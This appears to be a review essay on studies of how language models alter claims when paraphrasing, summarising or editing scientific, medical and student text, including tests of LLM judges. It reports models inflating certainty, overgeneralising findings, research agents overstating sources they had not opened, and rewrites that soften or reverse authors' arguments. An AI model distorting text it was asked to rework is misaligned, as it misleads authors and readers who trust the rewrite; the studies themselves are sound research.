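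They therefore estimate δ directly by having a judge, gpt-5.4-mini, compare the two texts. They label the texts Text A and Text B and don't tell the judge which is the original. The judge reasons about the signs of certainty in each, then picks one of five answers, from "Clearly A" through "No Clear Difference" to "Clearly B". Language models can favour a text because of its position, so the researchers ask again with the order reversed. If both answers favour the same text but with different strength, they keep the weaker answer. If the answers favour different texts, they count the pair as a tie. Each pair gets a score from −2 to +2, and they call it distorted if the score isn't zero.

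For the scientific sentences, reversing the order changed the answer for 7 to 18 per cent of pairs, depending on the task and on which model had written the rewrite. The researchers gave these pairs to a stronger model, GPT-5.1, which rated half of them as ties. For another third, its answer also changed with the order.

Belem and colleagues also tested the judge on pairs where they knew the right answer. It detected the change in 99 of 100 sentences that they had made less certain, and in 91 of 100 that they had made more certain. It was less accurate on 100 pairs built to express the same certainty, where it called 62 a tie and gave inconsistent answers on 25. In the remaining 13, it rated the edited text more certain in 9 and less certain in 4. These figures come from an earlier prompt with three possible answers, and 13 pairs are too few to establish a bias. But the 9-to-4 split is in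 the same direction as the inflation that the researchers later report for most models, so this check would be worth repeating with the final prompt and a larger sample.

### What 129 people made of it

To compare the judge with human readers, Belem and colleagues recruited 138 American adults with university degrees and kept 129 after quality checks. Each person compared 20 pairs of scientific sentences, from a set of 240, and chose from the same five answers as the judge.

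People disagreed a lot. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's α, was about 0.25, where 1 means everyone agrees and 0 means the answers agree no more than they would by chance. They therefore disagreed roughly three quarters as much as they would have by answering at random. They had all passed a screening test that required them to match the majority on at least four of five examples, which probably removed some of the more unusual readers.

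The researchers then compared each person with the average of everyone else, and did the same for the judge. They used Kendall's τ, a correlation based on how often two raters put items in the same order. People scored 0.34 on average and the judge scored 0.47. Ignoring ties, the judge put about 74 per cent of pairs of items in the same order as the consensus, and the average person about 67 per cent. The judge also scored 0.16 higher than the best older classifier.

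This supports using the judge in place of one human rater, but that is an easy standard to meet because human raters agree so little with each other. The volunteers were also general readers, and a specialist might care about a difference they ignored.

Even when agreement is low, the measure can show whether one model inflates certainty more than another if the disagreements are mostly random, because they then cancel out over hundreds of pairs. A verdict on a single sentence or paragraph deserves much less trust. For an author checking one paragraph, a result of "Slightly B" is about as informative as one stranger's opinion.

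Low agreement matters most for the absolute rate, because some of the pairs counted as distorted didn't really change in meaning. Suppose the judge catches 95 per cent of real shifts and wrongly flags 13 per cent of unchanged pairs, as in the controlled test. If *p* is the true rate, the measured rate will be 0.95*p* + 0.13(1 − *p*). A measured rate of 45 per cent then implies a true rate of about 39 per cent, but a measured rate of 20 per cent implies a true rate of only about 9 per cent. Real shifts are probably subtler than the ones the researchers made on purpose, so the judge may miss more of them, which would raise these estimates of the true rate.

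The rate also depends on how big a shift must be to count. When five models rewrote scientific findings as news, the distortion rate was 44 to 75 per cent on Belem and colleagues' standard measure, but 4 to 16 per cent when only the pairs where the judge answered "clearly" were counted. The best older classifier gave 29 to 42 per cent. The Cardiff group's rate of causal overstatement also fell when the group merged the steps that readers couldn't tell apart. The direction of the shifts is less sensitive to the threshold than the rate is, since four of Belem and colleagues' five models still had more upward than downward shifts under the strict count.

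### Planting the error and testing the judge

In November 2026, Kaliutau instead planted known errors and counted how many a judge missed. The audit used 80 short English passages from a competition dataset and changed one commitment in each. Forty edits changed a modal word, 29 changed a frequency or quantity word, such as "some streams" to "all streams", and 11 changed the precision of a figure.

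Each edit appeared in two versions of the passage, one with the other sentences unchanged and one in which the language model Gemma 4 31B reworded everything except the edited sentence. Four models then judged whether each version preserved the meaning of the original passage. They judged the reworded passages a second time using a short checklist, which covered qualifications, negation, possibility, frequency, scope and causal claims, and required them to reject any change in certainty even if the gist matched.

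All the edited passages should have failed. The table shows how many each judge approved, out of the usable verdicts.

| Judge | Edit alone | Edit in a reworded passage | Reworded passage, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |

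Qwen, for example, gave usable verdicts on 76 passages in both of the first two settings. In 26 of these, it rejected the edit alone but approved it once the surrounding text had changed, and it never did the opposite. False approvals thus rose by 26/76, or 34.2 percentage points. If rewording made no difference, each of the 26 switches would have been equally likely to go either way, and the chance of all 26 going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)²⁶, or about 3 in 100 million. Kaliutau ran eight such tests, and adjusting for that raises the figure to about 15 in 100 million. Even if the missing verdicts had all been the least favourable ones, the increase would still have been 30 points.

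Rewording raised the four judges' false approvals by 23 to 60 points, and the checklist reversed the increase, cutting them by 24 to 76 points. The checklist changed Qwen's verdict on 26 of 76 passages, all from approval to rejection.

DeepSeek's verdicts on one edit suggest why. The original passage said that "we often mistake familiarity for understanding", and the edit changed "often" to "always". DeepSeek rejected the edit when that was the only change. When the passage was also reworded, DeepSeek approved it, calling the change a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift", but rejected the same passage when given the checklist. It noticed the change each time, but without the checklist it didn't treat it as a difference in meaning in the reworded passage. The basic prompt asked only whether the rewrite preserved the meaning, and Bhagat and Hovy's annotators showed that people can also be lenient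 about that.

Kaliutau included two controls with every passage. One only added a heading to the original, which a judge should accept, and the other explicitly denied what the original said. The judges accepted 909 of 924 headings and rejected every denial, so they weren't answering at random. But five of the eight comparisons failed to meet the standards Kaliutau had set in advance because too many verdicts were missing, and one of those five also failed because GLM rejected too many headings. Both of Qwen's comparisons and Gemma's comparison with the checklist met the standards.

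A review of 24 of the reworded passages found that 20 had another possible change of meaning besides the planted one. This makes the false approvals look worse, because the judges had more than one reason to reject those passages. But it also makes the checklist result harder to interpret, since a judge with the checklist may have rejected a passage for some other change and missed the planted one.

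The audit also can't show how often the checklist leads a judge to reject a good paraphrase. Its test for this, a heading added to an otherwise untouched passage, is too easy, and Kaliutau suggests adding full, valid paraphrases. Belem and colleagues' results give some reason to worry. Having their judge reason about certainty before answering helped it detect real shifts, but it also found more differences that weren't there, as the number of equal pairs it called a tie fell from 73 to 62.

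The results are also limited because one person chose the edits, one model did the rewording, and each judge gave one verdict per passage in each setting. Gemma, the most lenient judge, had also written the reworded passages, though it was lenient about the edits alone too. All four judges are small or fast models, and a stronger one might do better. Because the errors were planted, the results don't measure how often models make such changes without being told to. But they do show that an LLM's confirmation that the meaning was preserved is weak evidence unless we know what the prompt told it to check.

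### Whether the author gains

A positive δ means that a paraphrase sounds more certain than the original, not that it flatters the expert. Suppose the nap researcher writes that the nurses who napped "may have had lighter workloads". If a model changes this to "had lighter workloads", δ is positive, but her study looks worse. If the model changes "no clear benefit" to "a possible benefit" for a treatment she developed, she looks better, even though the text may sound less certain.

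Other embellishments can leave δ near zero. A paraphrase can call the result "striking" or "the first of its kind", or omit the mention of the two hospitals, without making the finding sound more certain. An entailment model might detect that omission, and Kaliutau's checklist covers scope, but neither would distinguish a change that makes the study look broader from one that makes it look narrower.

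Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, comes closer to measuring grandness by counting rhetorical devices, such as lists of three, and comparing them with the markers that tie a claim to evidence. The method also separates real hedges from what Bakhshi calls performed hesitancy, which sounds uncertain without limiting any claim. This distinction would be useful for paraphrases, because a rewrite could replace "in this sample" with a remark about how complex the subject is, and a program that counts hedges could still rate it as cautious. In 225 argumentative essays, language models used more rhetorical devices relative to evidence markers than people did. But these were separate essays by different writers, so the comparison can't show how a model's rewrite changes an author's text.

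Measuring flattery would require labelling each claim by whether the author benefits when it is made stronger. Strengthening a main finding would usually count as flattering and strengthening a limitation as unflattering, while strengthening a rival's result could be either. None of the metrics described here includes that label, so they can show that a paraphrase changed what an expert claimed, but not that the change flattered the expert.

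## Tests of models rewriting scientific and medical text

Belem and colleagues tested five language models with a measure that shows how often models change claims and in which direction, but not who benefits from the changes. The tasks were similar to an expert asking a chatbot to reword a sentence.

### One sentence at a time

Belem and colleagues took 397 one-sentence scientific findings from SPICED, a collection that pairs findings in research papers with news reports of the same findings. They asked every model to paraphrase each finding and, separately, to rewrite it as a *New York Times* journalist. They also took 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, choosing half of them for their uncertain wording, and had the models paraphrase or simplify these. Their LLM judge compared the certainty of each rewrite with that of its source. The table shows how often certainty changed and the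 ratio of increases to decreases.

| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news | Increases per decrease | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, simplified | Increases per decrease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 0.9 | 25.8% | 12.5% | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 1.5 | 29.1% | 20.1% | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 1.7 | 24.3% | 26.8% | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 2.0 | 31.1% | 18.2% | 1.9 |
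| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 1.0 | 38.3% | 26.0% | 0.6 |

A rate of 37.5 to 64 per cent is high for a task that gives a model no reason to alter the claim. The prompt may explain part of it, because it included an instruction to avoid copying phrases from the scientific source. A model that can't reuse "may be associated with" has to replace it, and the judge might rate almost any replacement as slightly stronger or weaker. Light editing, such as a grammar check, has no such restriction, so it probably changes certainty less often. The best older classifier also gave lower rates for the same paraphrases, between 25 and 36 per cent.

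Careless rewording alone should raise and lower certainty about equally often. GPT-5.4 nano and Llama did this on the scientific sentences, but the other three models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. On the X-ray sentences, four of the five models raised certainty more often than they lowered it, while Llama weakened about 20 per cent of the sentences and strengthened about 12 per cent. A tendency to inflate certainty is therefore common in these models, but a model can rewrite text without it.

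Some of the changes strengthened claims enough to matter to a referee. One paper said that the influence of peers and of a medical specialty's culture "appears to be" a factor in antibiotic decisions, and Claude Haiku wrote that the decision "is heavily influenced" by them. Another concluded that vitamin D and circuit training "would have positive effects" on abdominal fat in elderly women with diabetes, and Claude Haiku wrote that the programme "significantly reduced" it. In a research paper, "significantly" implies a statistical test, which the source sentence did not mention.

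Hedged sentences have more room to gain certainty than to lose it, and the reverse is true of flat assertions, so Belem and colleagues ranked the sources by certainty and compared the least certain quarter with the most certain. On the scientific sentences, every model except GPT-5.4 nano strengthened 50 to 75 per cent of the most hedged sources, while the models weakened 20 to 50 per cent of the most confident ones. On the X-ray sentences, the models strengthened 25 to 30 per cent of the uncertain sources, and most of them weakened fewer than 16 per cent of the certain ones. Llama was again the exception, weakening confident sentences at least as often as it strengthened hedged ones.

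If the models were only moving every sentence towards an average level of confidence, these two rates should be about equal. Claude Haiku and Gemini also strengthened about a fifth of the scientific sentences that were already among the most confident. Gemini, for example, changed "We show" to "Our analysis proves". But the hedged sentences changed most, and authors usually word these with the most care.

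### News versions by models and by people

Asking for a news sentence raised the distortion rate for all five models. Claude Haiku and Gemini often used the stock openings of science journalism. One paper said that its studies "provide evidence" that growth factors can make certain amputation wounds regenerate. Both models wrote that scientists or researchers "have discovered" this. GPT-5.4 nano usually kept the paper's voice, with phrases like "We find", and had the lowest distortion rate.

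The news versions also contained embellishments that a certainty score could miss. Qwen3 added that the same finding was "offering new hope for advanced healing therapies". Another paper reported the "remarkable efficacy" of its own drug delivery system. Llama called this a "breakthrough", while Claude Haiku toned the claim down to "shows promise".

Belem and colleagues also ran their judge on the human-written news sentences in SPICED, and it found a change of certainty in 23.9 per cent of them. The models' rates were roughly two to three times as high, but the researchers describe this as a check on magnitude, not a controlled comparison. The journalists were writing whole stories for their own editors and had information beyond the one sentence the models were given.

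The selection of sentences probably also favoured the humans. Belem and colleagues kept only findings whose news version human raters had given at least 4 out of 5 for how well its information matched the paper's. That may have removed the human versions that strayed furthest from the paper, while the models' rewrites were not filtered this way. A fair test would give journalists and models the same sentences with the same instructions.

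### Larger models, repeated rewrites and whole abstracts

All but one of the models in the table are small or cheap, and an expert might pay for a better one. Belem and colleagues tried larger versions on two of the tasks. On news rewriting, Claude Opus 4.7 changed certainty in 55.7 per cent of sentences, against 74.8 per cent for Claude Haiku. Gemini 3.5 Flash improved less, to 69.5 per cent, and the full GPT-5.4, at 46.1 per cent, was no better than its smallest version.

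GPT-5.4 made 15.1 per cent of the news sentences more certain and 31 per cent less certain. When it paraphrased X-ray sentences, it strengthened 16.2 per cent and weakened under 3 per cent. The same model can therefore lean towards caution on one task and confidence on another, so a reputation for either is a poor guide to what it will do with a particular draft.

Authors often run a draft through a model several times. To imitate this, the researchers had each model paraphrase its own output until it had five versions, and compared each version with the original. For the scientific findings, nearly all the change came in the first version. For the X-ray sentences, the changes accumulated: Claude Haiku had strengthened 20 per cent of them after one paraphrase and 40 per cent after five, while the share it had weakened stayed about the same. In one series, "There could be tiny pleural effusions"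 (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present". No single step looks drastic, so an author who compares each draft only with the previous one could miss the overall change.

The X-ray sentences had about three times as many hedging words as the scientific ones (4.84 per 100 words against 1.54), so there were more to lose with each rewrite. The researchers don't claim that this explains the difference, but if it does, heavily hedged scientific writing might lose its hedging in the same way.

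Experts usually paste in more than a sentence. Belem and colleagues collected 500 abstracts from 2020, before chatbots could have polished them, and had the models rephrase each one at about the same length or summarise it in a sentence. Between 15 and 25 per cent of the claims that the judge could match had changed in certainty. Increases outnumbered decreases by between 3 and 11 to one, a much larger imbalance than for single sentences. Claude Haiku made 21 per cent of the claims more certain and fewer than 2 per cent less certain. Even GPT-5.4 nano, which had strengthened and weakened single scientific findings about equally often, strengthened three claims for each one it weakened.

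This result is closest to an author's real situation, but it is less reliable because the researchers had no controlled test of the judge for whole abstracts. They also pooled one-sentence summaries with rephrasings. A one-sentence summary has little room for hedges, so the tilt towards certainty may be milder when an author asks only for a rephrasing. For whole X-ray reports, the rates were only 2 to 5 per cent, and Llama again showed no tilt.

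### Summaries that broaden the finding

A rewrite can keep every "may" and still claim too much if it extends a result to people the study didn't include. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for such overgeneralisation in 4,900 summaries by ten models. The models summarised 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full-length medical articles.

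The researchers classed a conclusion as generalised if it had any of three features. The first is a generic statement, which describes a category without saying how many of its members the claim covers, as in "parental warmth is protective". The second is the present tense, because "reduced" reports what happened in a sample, while "reduces" suggests that it happens generally. The third is a recommendation. For example, one abstract mentioned implications for government communicators, and Claude 2 wrote that they "should consider" more formal designs. A summary counted as overgeneralised if it had at least one of these features and the original had none.

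Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had a generalised conclusion. When the models were simply asked for a summary, the number rose to 46 for DeepSeek, 65 for ChatGPT-4o and 89 for Llama 3.3. Peters and Chin-Yee report increases of 26 to 73 per cent for these models across three prompts, measured as a share of all 100 abstracts. Only 80 abstracts had a narrow conclusion to broaden, so this range understates how often the models broadened one. Llama's highest rate was 73 of the 80, or 91 per cent.

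The Claude models did best, and none differed significantly from the original abstracts. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet still produced 40 generalised conclusions from the medical abstracts, twice as many as the originals had, and the difference only narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.064).

When the prompt told the models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 1.9 times as high as with the plain request (confidence interval 1.1 to 3.3). DeepSeek's count of generalised conclusions rose from 46 to 87, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. The prompt didn't mention scope, and a summary that changes "reduced" to "reduces" contains no obvious inaccuracy. Belem and colleagues had more success with an instruction that explicitly mentioned certainty.

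Peters and Chin-Yee also had a better human comparison than the news sentences in SPICED, because people and models had summarised the same texts. Experts had summarised all 100 medical articles for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for clinicians. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries as in the expert ones, which didn't differ significantly from the articles in this respect. But these experts were writing for other doctors, and a university press officer promoting a study might have done no better than the models.

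How serious this is depends on which changes one counts. In one abstract, bariatric surgery "was associated" with fewer obesity-related cancers among adults with obesity. DeepSeek kept the patients and the comparison but wrote "is associated", which counted as an overgeneralisation, though many readers would see no difference. In another abstract, two weekly doses of dulaglutide beat a placebo at controlling blood sugar over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. This leaves out the dose, the duration and the comparison with a placebo, and a doctor could act on the broader claim.

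Broadening a claim doesn't necessarily make it more impressive, either. ChatGPT-3.5 turned a trial's finding that coffee "did not result in" significantly more premature heartbeats into a general statement that coffee does not increase them, which is broader but still a null result.

### Newer models

The newest models in that study date from early 2025, so its rates are a poor guide to what an expert would get today. Newer models may still have the same tendency. *Generics in science communication* (2026) reports that language models rated scientific conclusions, including generic ones, higher than laypeople or experts did. It warns that chatbots may therefore summarise findings more broadly than the scientists who made them would accept.

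Tests of more recent models mostly involve a harder task than paraphrasing. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) studied seven systems that search the literature and write a report with citations. For each conclusion in a report, one program collected supporting evidence from the cited documents and another looked for limits and counterevidence. An LLM judge then scored how far the conclusion overstated what the documents showed. GPT Sol 5.6 materially overstated about a quarter of its conclusions. Claude Opus 5.5 overstated 45 to 54 per cent, depending on the set of questions, and Gemini Deep Research 85 to 93 per cent.

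These systems had to reconcile many documents, and they may have overstated some conclusions because they hadn't read the sources. GPT Luna 5.6, for instance, opened only 19 per cent of the pages it cited. A model rewording one pasted paragraph, by contrast, is given the whole source. The scale measures only overstatement, so it can't show whether the systems understated other conclusions as often. The results are good evidence that current models still overstate their sources, but they don't measure how often paraphrases do so.

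The overstatement can also work against the person asking. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) took 40 research questions from newly accepted papers. When asked for a judgement, GPT-6-Astra correctly classed 98 per cent of them as unstudied, but it said so plainly in only 8 per cent of its ordinary answers. Models instead made open questions sound partly studied and overstated what related papers had established. This is hard to explain as flattery, because a researcher who hopes to hear that her idea is new gets an answer that inflates other people's work at the expense of hers.

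### Spin that survives the rewrite

Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, tested how models handle text that its author has already embellished. They used the 30 abstracts from the Boutron group's experiment with cancer researchers. Each abstract reported a trial whose main result was not significant, and each came in its original version, with spin, and a neutral version. One original abstract concluded that a breast cancer treatment was "at least as effective" as its comparator, while the neutral version said it "was not more effective".

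Spin raised the experts' ratings of the treatments by 0.71 points out of ten, and it raised each of the 22 models' ratings by more. Even the models that were good at recognising spin gave the spun treatments too much credit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, classified 97 per cent of the abstracts correctly when asked whether they contained spin.

Yun and colleagues then had the models rewrite the abstracts in language simple enough for a ten-year-old. Three models rated the treatments based on these summaries, and scored them 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the summary came from a spun abstract. The gap was about as large as for the abstracts themselves, which suggests that the rewriting preserved the spin without amplifying it.

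However, the comparison could not detect optimism that a model added equally to the spun and neutral versions, since that would not change the gap between them. No human readers rated the summaries, and the size of the gap depended more on which model rated the summaries than on which model wrote them. The models were also old; GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the newest.

A faithful paraphrase keeps any spin in the abstract, so an expert who wants to know whether her abstract oversells the trial will learn more by asking the model directly than from a paraphrase.

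### A press office tries ChatGPT

Controlled tests can miss problems that a professional would notice at once. For a year starting in December 2023, the press team for the journal *Science* tested whether ChatGPT Plus could write the team's summaries of forthcoming papers for reporters. Abigail Eisenstadt, the senior writer who led the test, described it in The Last Word on Nothing's *Why Science's press team won't be using AI to write releases* and in Grammar Girl's *What a 'Science' magazine experiment says about the future of AI*. The team gave the chatbot about 64 papers with three prompts, one based on the team's own template. The writer who had already covered each paper scored the results.

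The average scores fell between two and three out of five. According to the report's summary in CASW's *Can ChatGPT Help Science Writers?*, the chatbot "did not meet SciPak's standards" (SciPak is the team's name for its press package). Two complaints concern embellishment. ChatGPT used "groundbreaking" so often that the team changed a prompt to forbid it, and it confused correlation with causation more than once. For a paper on a correlation between childhood body mass index and schizophrenia, it proposed the headline "Childhood obesity increases schizophrenia risk, new study finds". Eisenstadt told The Last Word on Nothing that an editor would have had to read the whole study to catch this.

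The writers knew which summaries were the chatbot's, and they were judging a tool that some people expected to replace them. Eisenstadt still chose them as judges because someone who hadn't read the paper wouldn't notice if a summary left out the sample size or didn't mention that the subjects were mice. Her choice was reasonable, but it makes the scores unreliable as a comparison with human writing. The team also nominated some papers for being technical or controversial, and it used no reasoning models.

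The test did not count distortions, so ChatGPT's rate can't be compared with that of human writers. University press officers make the same kind of mistake that ChatGPT made in its headline. *Science*'s writers hold themselves to a stricter standard, and ChatGPT may have fallen short of it while doing no worse than an average press office.

### Why one study found few changes

In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, four researchers compared scientific claims with rewrites by the model gpt-oss-120b and judged that 81.8 per cent of the rewrites preserved the meaning. That is higher than the 37.5 to 64 per cent that Belem and colleagues found for paraphrases, but the two studies differ in almost everything that could affect the rate.

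The claims in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* can be checked against a table or figure, such as the claim that 46.6 per cent of participants were primary school graduates, and they contain no hedges that a rewrite could remove. The prompts also specified that the model "must not alter the factual content" and that all changes should be "purely stylistic and decorative". In two of the four conditions that the annotators checked, the model inserted only a single word into the original. The annotators didn't check the rewrites from requests to fix grammar or improve fluency, which are probably what authors ask for most.

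The definition of a change matters even more. Under their guidelines, annotators counted a switch from "20%" to "approximately 20%" as a change of meaning, but a switch from "consistently outperforms" to "arguably outperforms" as only a shift in tone. The guidelines were stricter about precision than about certainty, and Belem and colleagues measured only certainty. One paper described it as "intriguing to observe" a pattern in a figure. A model asked to impress reviewers wrote instead that the figure "compellingly demonstrates" the pattern. Under the guidelines, that is largely a shift in tone, though a sceptical referee would probably object to it.

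The researchers also removed some rewrites that had probably changed the meaning before the annotators saw them. Of the rewrites meant to sound more cautious, 26 per cent had a hedge directly before a number, a unit or a comparison, and a program filtered these out. The annotators judged the meaning preserved in 78 per cent of the cautious rewrites that remained. If every removed rewrite had counted as a change in meaning, the figure would have been about 58 per cent.

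Different thresholds for what counts as a changed meaning could alone explain most of the difference between the two studies. Even for news rewrites, the strict count by Belem and colleagues gave at most 16 per cent, which is below the 18 per cent of judgements that found a changed meaning in the supposedly contrary study. The annotators also differed, with one finding a change in 5 per cent of the claims they judged and another in 33 per cent. Both studies are consistent with the view that small shifts in a claim's strength are common, while changes that most readers would call a different claim are uncommon. The small shifts can still matter to an author who writes for specialists.

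The annotators found changes in meaning most often, in about a quarter of judgements, when the prompt asked for text that would impress reviewers. This happened even though the same prompt told the model not to change any facts.

### Whose text it was

None of these tests can show that a model flatters the person who asks by strengthening their findings, because almost none of them presented the text as that person's own work. Belem and colleagues gave the models "an English text" or a sentence from a radiology report. Peters and Chin-Yee asked for summaries of published articles, and the *Science* team used other people's papers.

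*How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* came closest to presenting the text as the user's own work. One of its 25 prompt wordings began "I am submitting this paper to NeurIPS", a leading machine learning conference. But the study had no matching prompt in which the paper belonged to someone else, and the annotators didn't examine the rewrites from that group of prompts. The requests to impress reviewers don't show whether models flatter authors either, since a model that embellishes a text on request is following instructions.

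## Changes that do not favour the author

No one has properly tested whether models treat a user's own work differently, but the changes they make are a clue. If models rewrite text to flatter its author, most of their changes should help the author, but many do not. Models also soften firm opinions, remove first-person writing and occasionally reverse an argument. Whatever causes these changes may also cause the inflated claims.

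### Four explanations

Suppose the nap researcher and a rival each ask a model to polish a paper. The nap researcher found that naps probably reduce charting errors, and the rival found that they probably make no difference. The nap researcher admits that the nurses who napped may have had lighter workloads, and the rival admits that the sample may have been too small. A model might alter these claims for at least four reasons, and each would produce a different pattern of changes.

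| Explanation | Nap researcher's finding | Rival's finding | Admitted weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | more certain | more certain | played down |
| Pull towards a confident common style | more certain | more certain | more certain |
| The model's own leaning towards naps | more certain | less certain | nap researcher's played down, rival's played up |
| Ordinary error | no consistent direction | no consistent direction | no consistent direction |

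Flattery and a confident common style differ only in their effect on the weaknesses, so researchers can't distinguish them just by counting how often findings gain certainty. Both explanations can also be true at once.

### What models did to 86 student essays

The editing experiment in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* used essays for or against self-driving cars, written by 86 university students in 2021, before ChatGPT. A human expert commented on each draft and the student revised it. To compare the students' revisions with those of LLMs, the researchers later gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They tried five kinds of instruction: general revision, minimal edits, grammar correction, completing the essay from its first paragraph, and expansion.

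Measured by embeddings, all three models changed the essays more than the students did and in much the same direction, while the students' revisions went in various directions. The models also replaced far more of the words, as measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two texts use the same words equally often and rises as their word use diverges. The students' revisions scored about 0.2 to 0.3. Claude, which changed the essays least of the three models, averaged 0.48 for general revisions, and GPT-5 mini scored nearly three times as high as the students.

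The models' revisions did the most harm to first-person writing. In general revisions, the models cut pronouns by 40 to 60 per cent and used 57 to 90 per cent more adjectives, while the students typically changed any part of speech by less than 5 per cent. Losing pronouns may not matter to a scientist, but when a student's argument rests on a friend's car accident, it makes the essay less personal and arguably less persuasive.

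Some edits changed the student's argument. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps" America was not ready for self-driving cars. Asked to correct the grammar, Claude deleted "perhaps" and reversed the first claim to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", but kept the conclusion that America was not ready. The edited text contradicts itself, but a measure of certainty would record the change only as inflation.

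Another student concluded that self-driving cars "will be more of a hindrance to society than a help". GPT-5 mini's minimal edit changed this to say that they "present serious trade-offs". Its grammar edit still described the cars as a hindrance, but qualified the claim with "likely" and "the near term" and added a recommendation for further testing. The expert's comments don't explain this softening, because the student received the same comments and kept the original conclusion word for word. A third student was wary of the cars and would not buy one. GPT-5 mini's general revision kept the wariness but added "I support the continued development and careful integration" of the technology.

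Flattery doesn't easily explain these examples, although a teacher might prefer the more balanced versions. The researchers chose the examples to illustrate the problem, so we can't use them to estimate how often a conclusion changed.

The instructions were also less restrictive than their names suggest. The "minimal" prompt told the model to "rewrite this essay" at a similar length, which left it free to change everything else. The grammar prompt usually included the expert's comments, some about claims and evidence, so a model that revised the argument may have been following those comments. Without them, the three models' grammar edits moved the essays by only 0.010 to 0.013 on one embedding measure. With them, Gemini's edits moved the essays by 0.033 and GPT-5 mini's by 0.042. An expert who asks only for a grammar check will probably get a much lighter edit than the paper's headline finding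 implies.

### One measure, opposite conclusions

Embedding distance mixes style with meaning. Changing "I can't stand these cars" to "these vehicles are objectionable" moves the embedding, although the opinion is much the same. Deleting "may" hardly moves it, as Belem and colleagues' test showed. The length of an arrow on an embedding plot therefore doesn't prove whether a model changed the author's claims.

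Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same kind of measure. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* treats movement between embeddings as a change of meaning. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had three models rewrite personal stories and compared the rewrites with the originals using the same embedding model, MiniLM. The average similarity was 0.84 to 0.90, which van Nuenen took as confirmation that the models had mainly changed the form. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) found that 87 per cent of their similarity scores were above 0.95 and concluded that rewriting retains the core content.

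Measured similarity also depends on the embedding model. In *Quantifying the Risks of LLM- and Tool-assisted Rephrasing to Linguistic Diversity*, Wang and Spitz (2025) scored the same rephrased paragraphs with two embedding models. For paragraphs rephrased by language models, the average similarity to the original was 0.91 on one and 0.98 on the other, so the first suggests a noticeable change and the second almost none.

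"Core content retained" is therefore a reasonable claim about topic. Sourati and colleagues didn't measure certainty, scope or causality separately, so the claim is compatible with the finding that models often change how certain a statement is.

### A pull towards one kind of prose

The evidence that models make style more uniform is much stronger. Sourati and colleagues' study, since published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, covers more than 880,000 texts. Most come from a comparison of Reddit stories, local news and computer science abstracts before and after ChatGPT's release. In all three, writing complexity varied less between texts after the release. The comparison can't show that ChatGPT caused the change, and the abstracts had already been growing more alike for years.

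In a controlled test, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrote 1,000 abstracts and 1,000 Reddit posts from before ChatGPT. The variation in complexity fell by 21 to 50 per cent in most conditions. One exception was Llama 3's grammar corrections, which if anything left the abstracts more varied.

Rewriting also changed what sort of person the author seemed to be. Sourati and colleagues trained programs to predict authors' traits from the original texts, then ran them on the rewrites. The predictions became less accurate and shifted towards authors who were older, male, Democratic and less empathic. Few people would want to seem less empathic, and a Republican probably wouldn't want to be taken for a Democrat, though some authors might like to sound older and more authoritative. Human readers might not notice the cues the programs used.

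Those models are old, but van Nuenen found a similar shift in GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Across 300 stories, all 13 of the style features measured moved in the same direction in all three models' rewrites. The rewrites had fewer contractions and first-person pronouns, longer words, more commas and a more varied vocabulary. They also had more abstract nouns and fewer connectives such as "because" and "therefore", so the narrators explained their reasoning less.

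The changes were about as large when the prompt said "rewrite" as when it said "improve", so the models weren't simply responding to a request to make the author look better. Asking them to preserve the author's voice made the average change 32 per cent smaller but mostly left its direction the same.

If models pull text towards a common style, they should change it most when it starts furthest from that style. Contractions followed this pattern, falling in frequency by 1.15 standard deviations in transcribed oral histories, 0.53 in Reddit posts and 0.11 in written recollections, which were already fairly formal. A human copy editor correcting informal writing might produce the same pattern, so this doesn't show that the pull is specific to AI.

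Conventional writing software changes a writer's vocabulary less than language models do. Wang and Spitz rephrased 819 paragraphs with six language models and four writing assistants. On a scale where 1 means identical vocabulary, Grammarly's versions scored 0.90 against the originals, while every language model scored below 0.6. In some types of text, the commercial models widened the vocabulary much more than across the whole collection. Wang and Spitz suggest that these models replace the writers' words with their own default vocabulary.

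### The model's own leanings

Besides giving texts a common style, models shift the opinions in them. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to improve social media posts on contested topics while preserving the author's voice and meaning. Five classifiers scored each post before and after rewriting, from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The main analysis included only rewrites that stayed on the author's side, since few people would publish a post that contradicted their own view.

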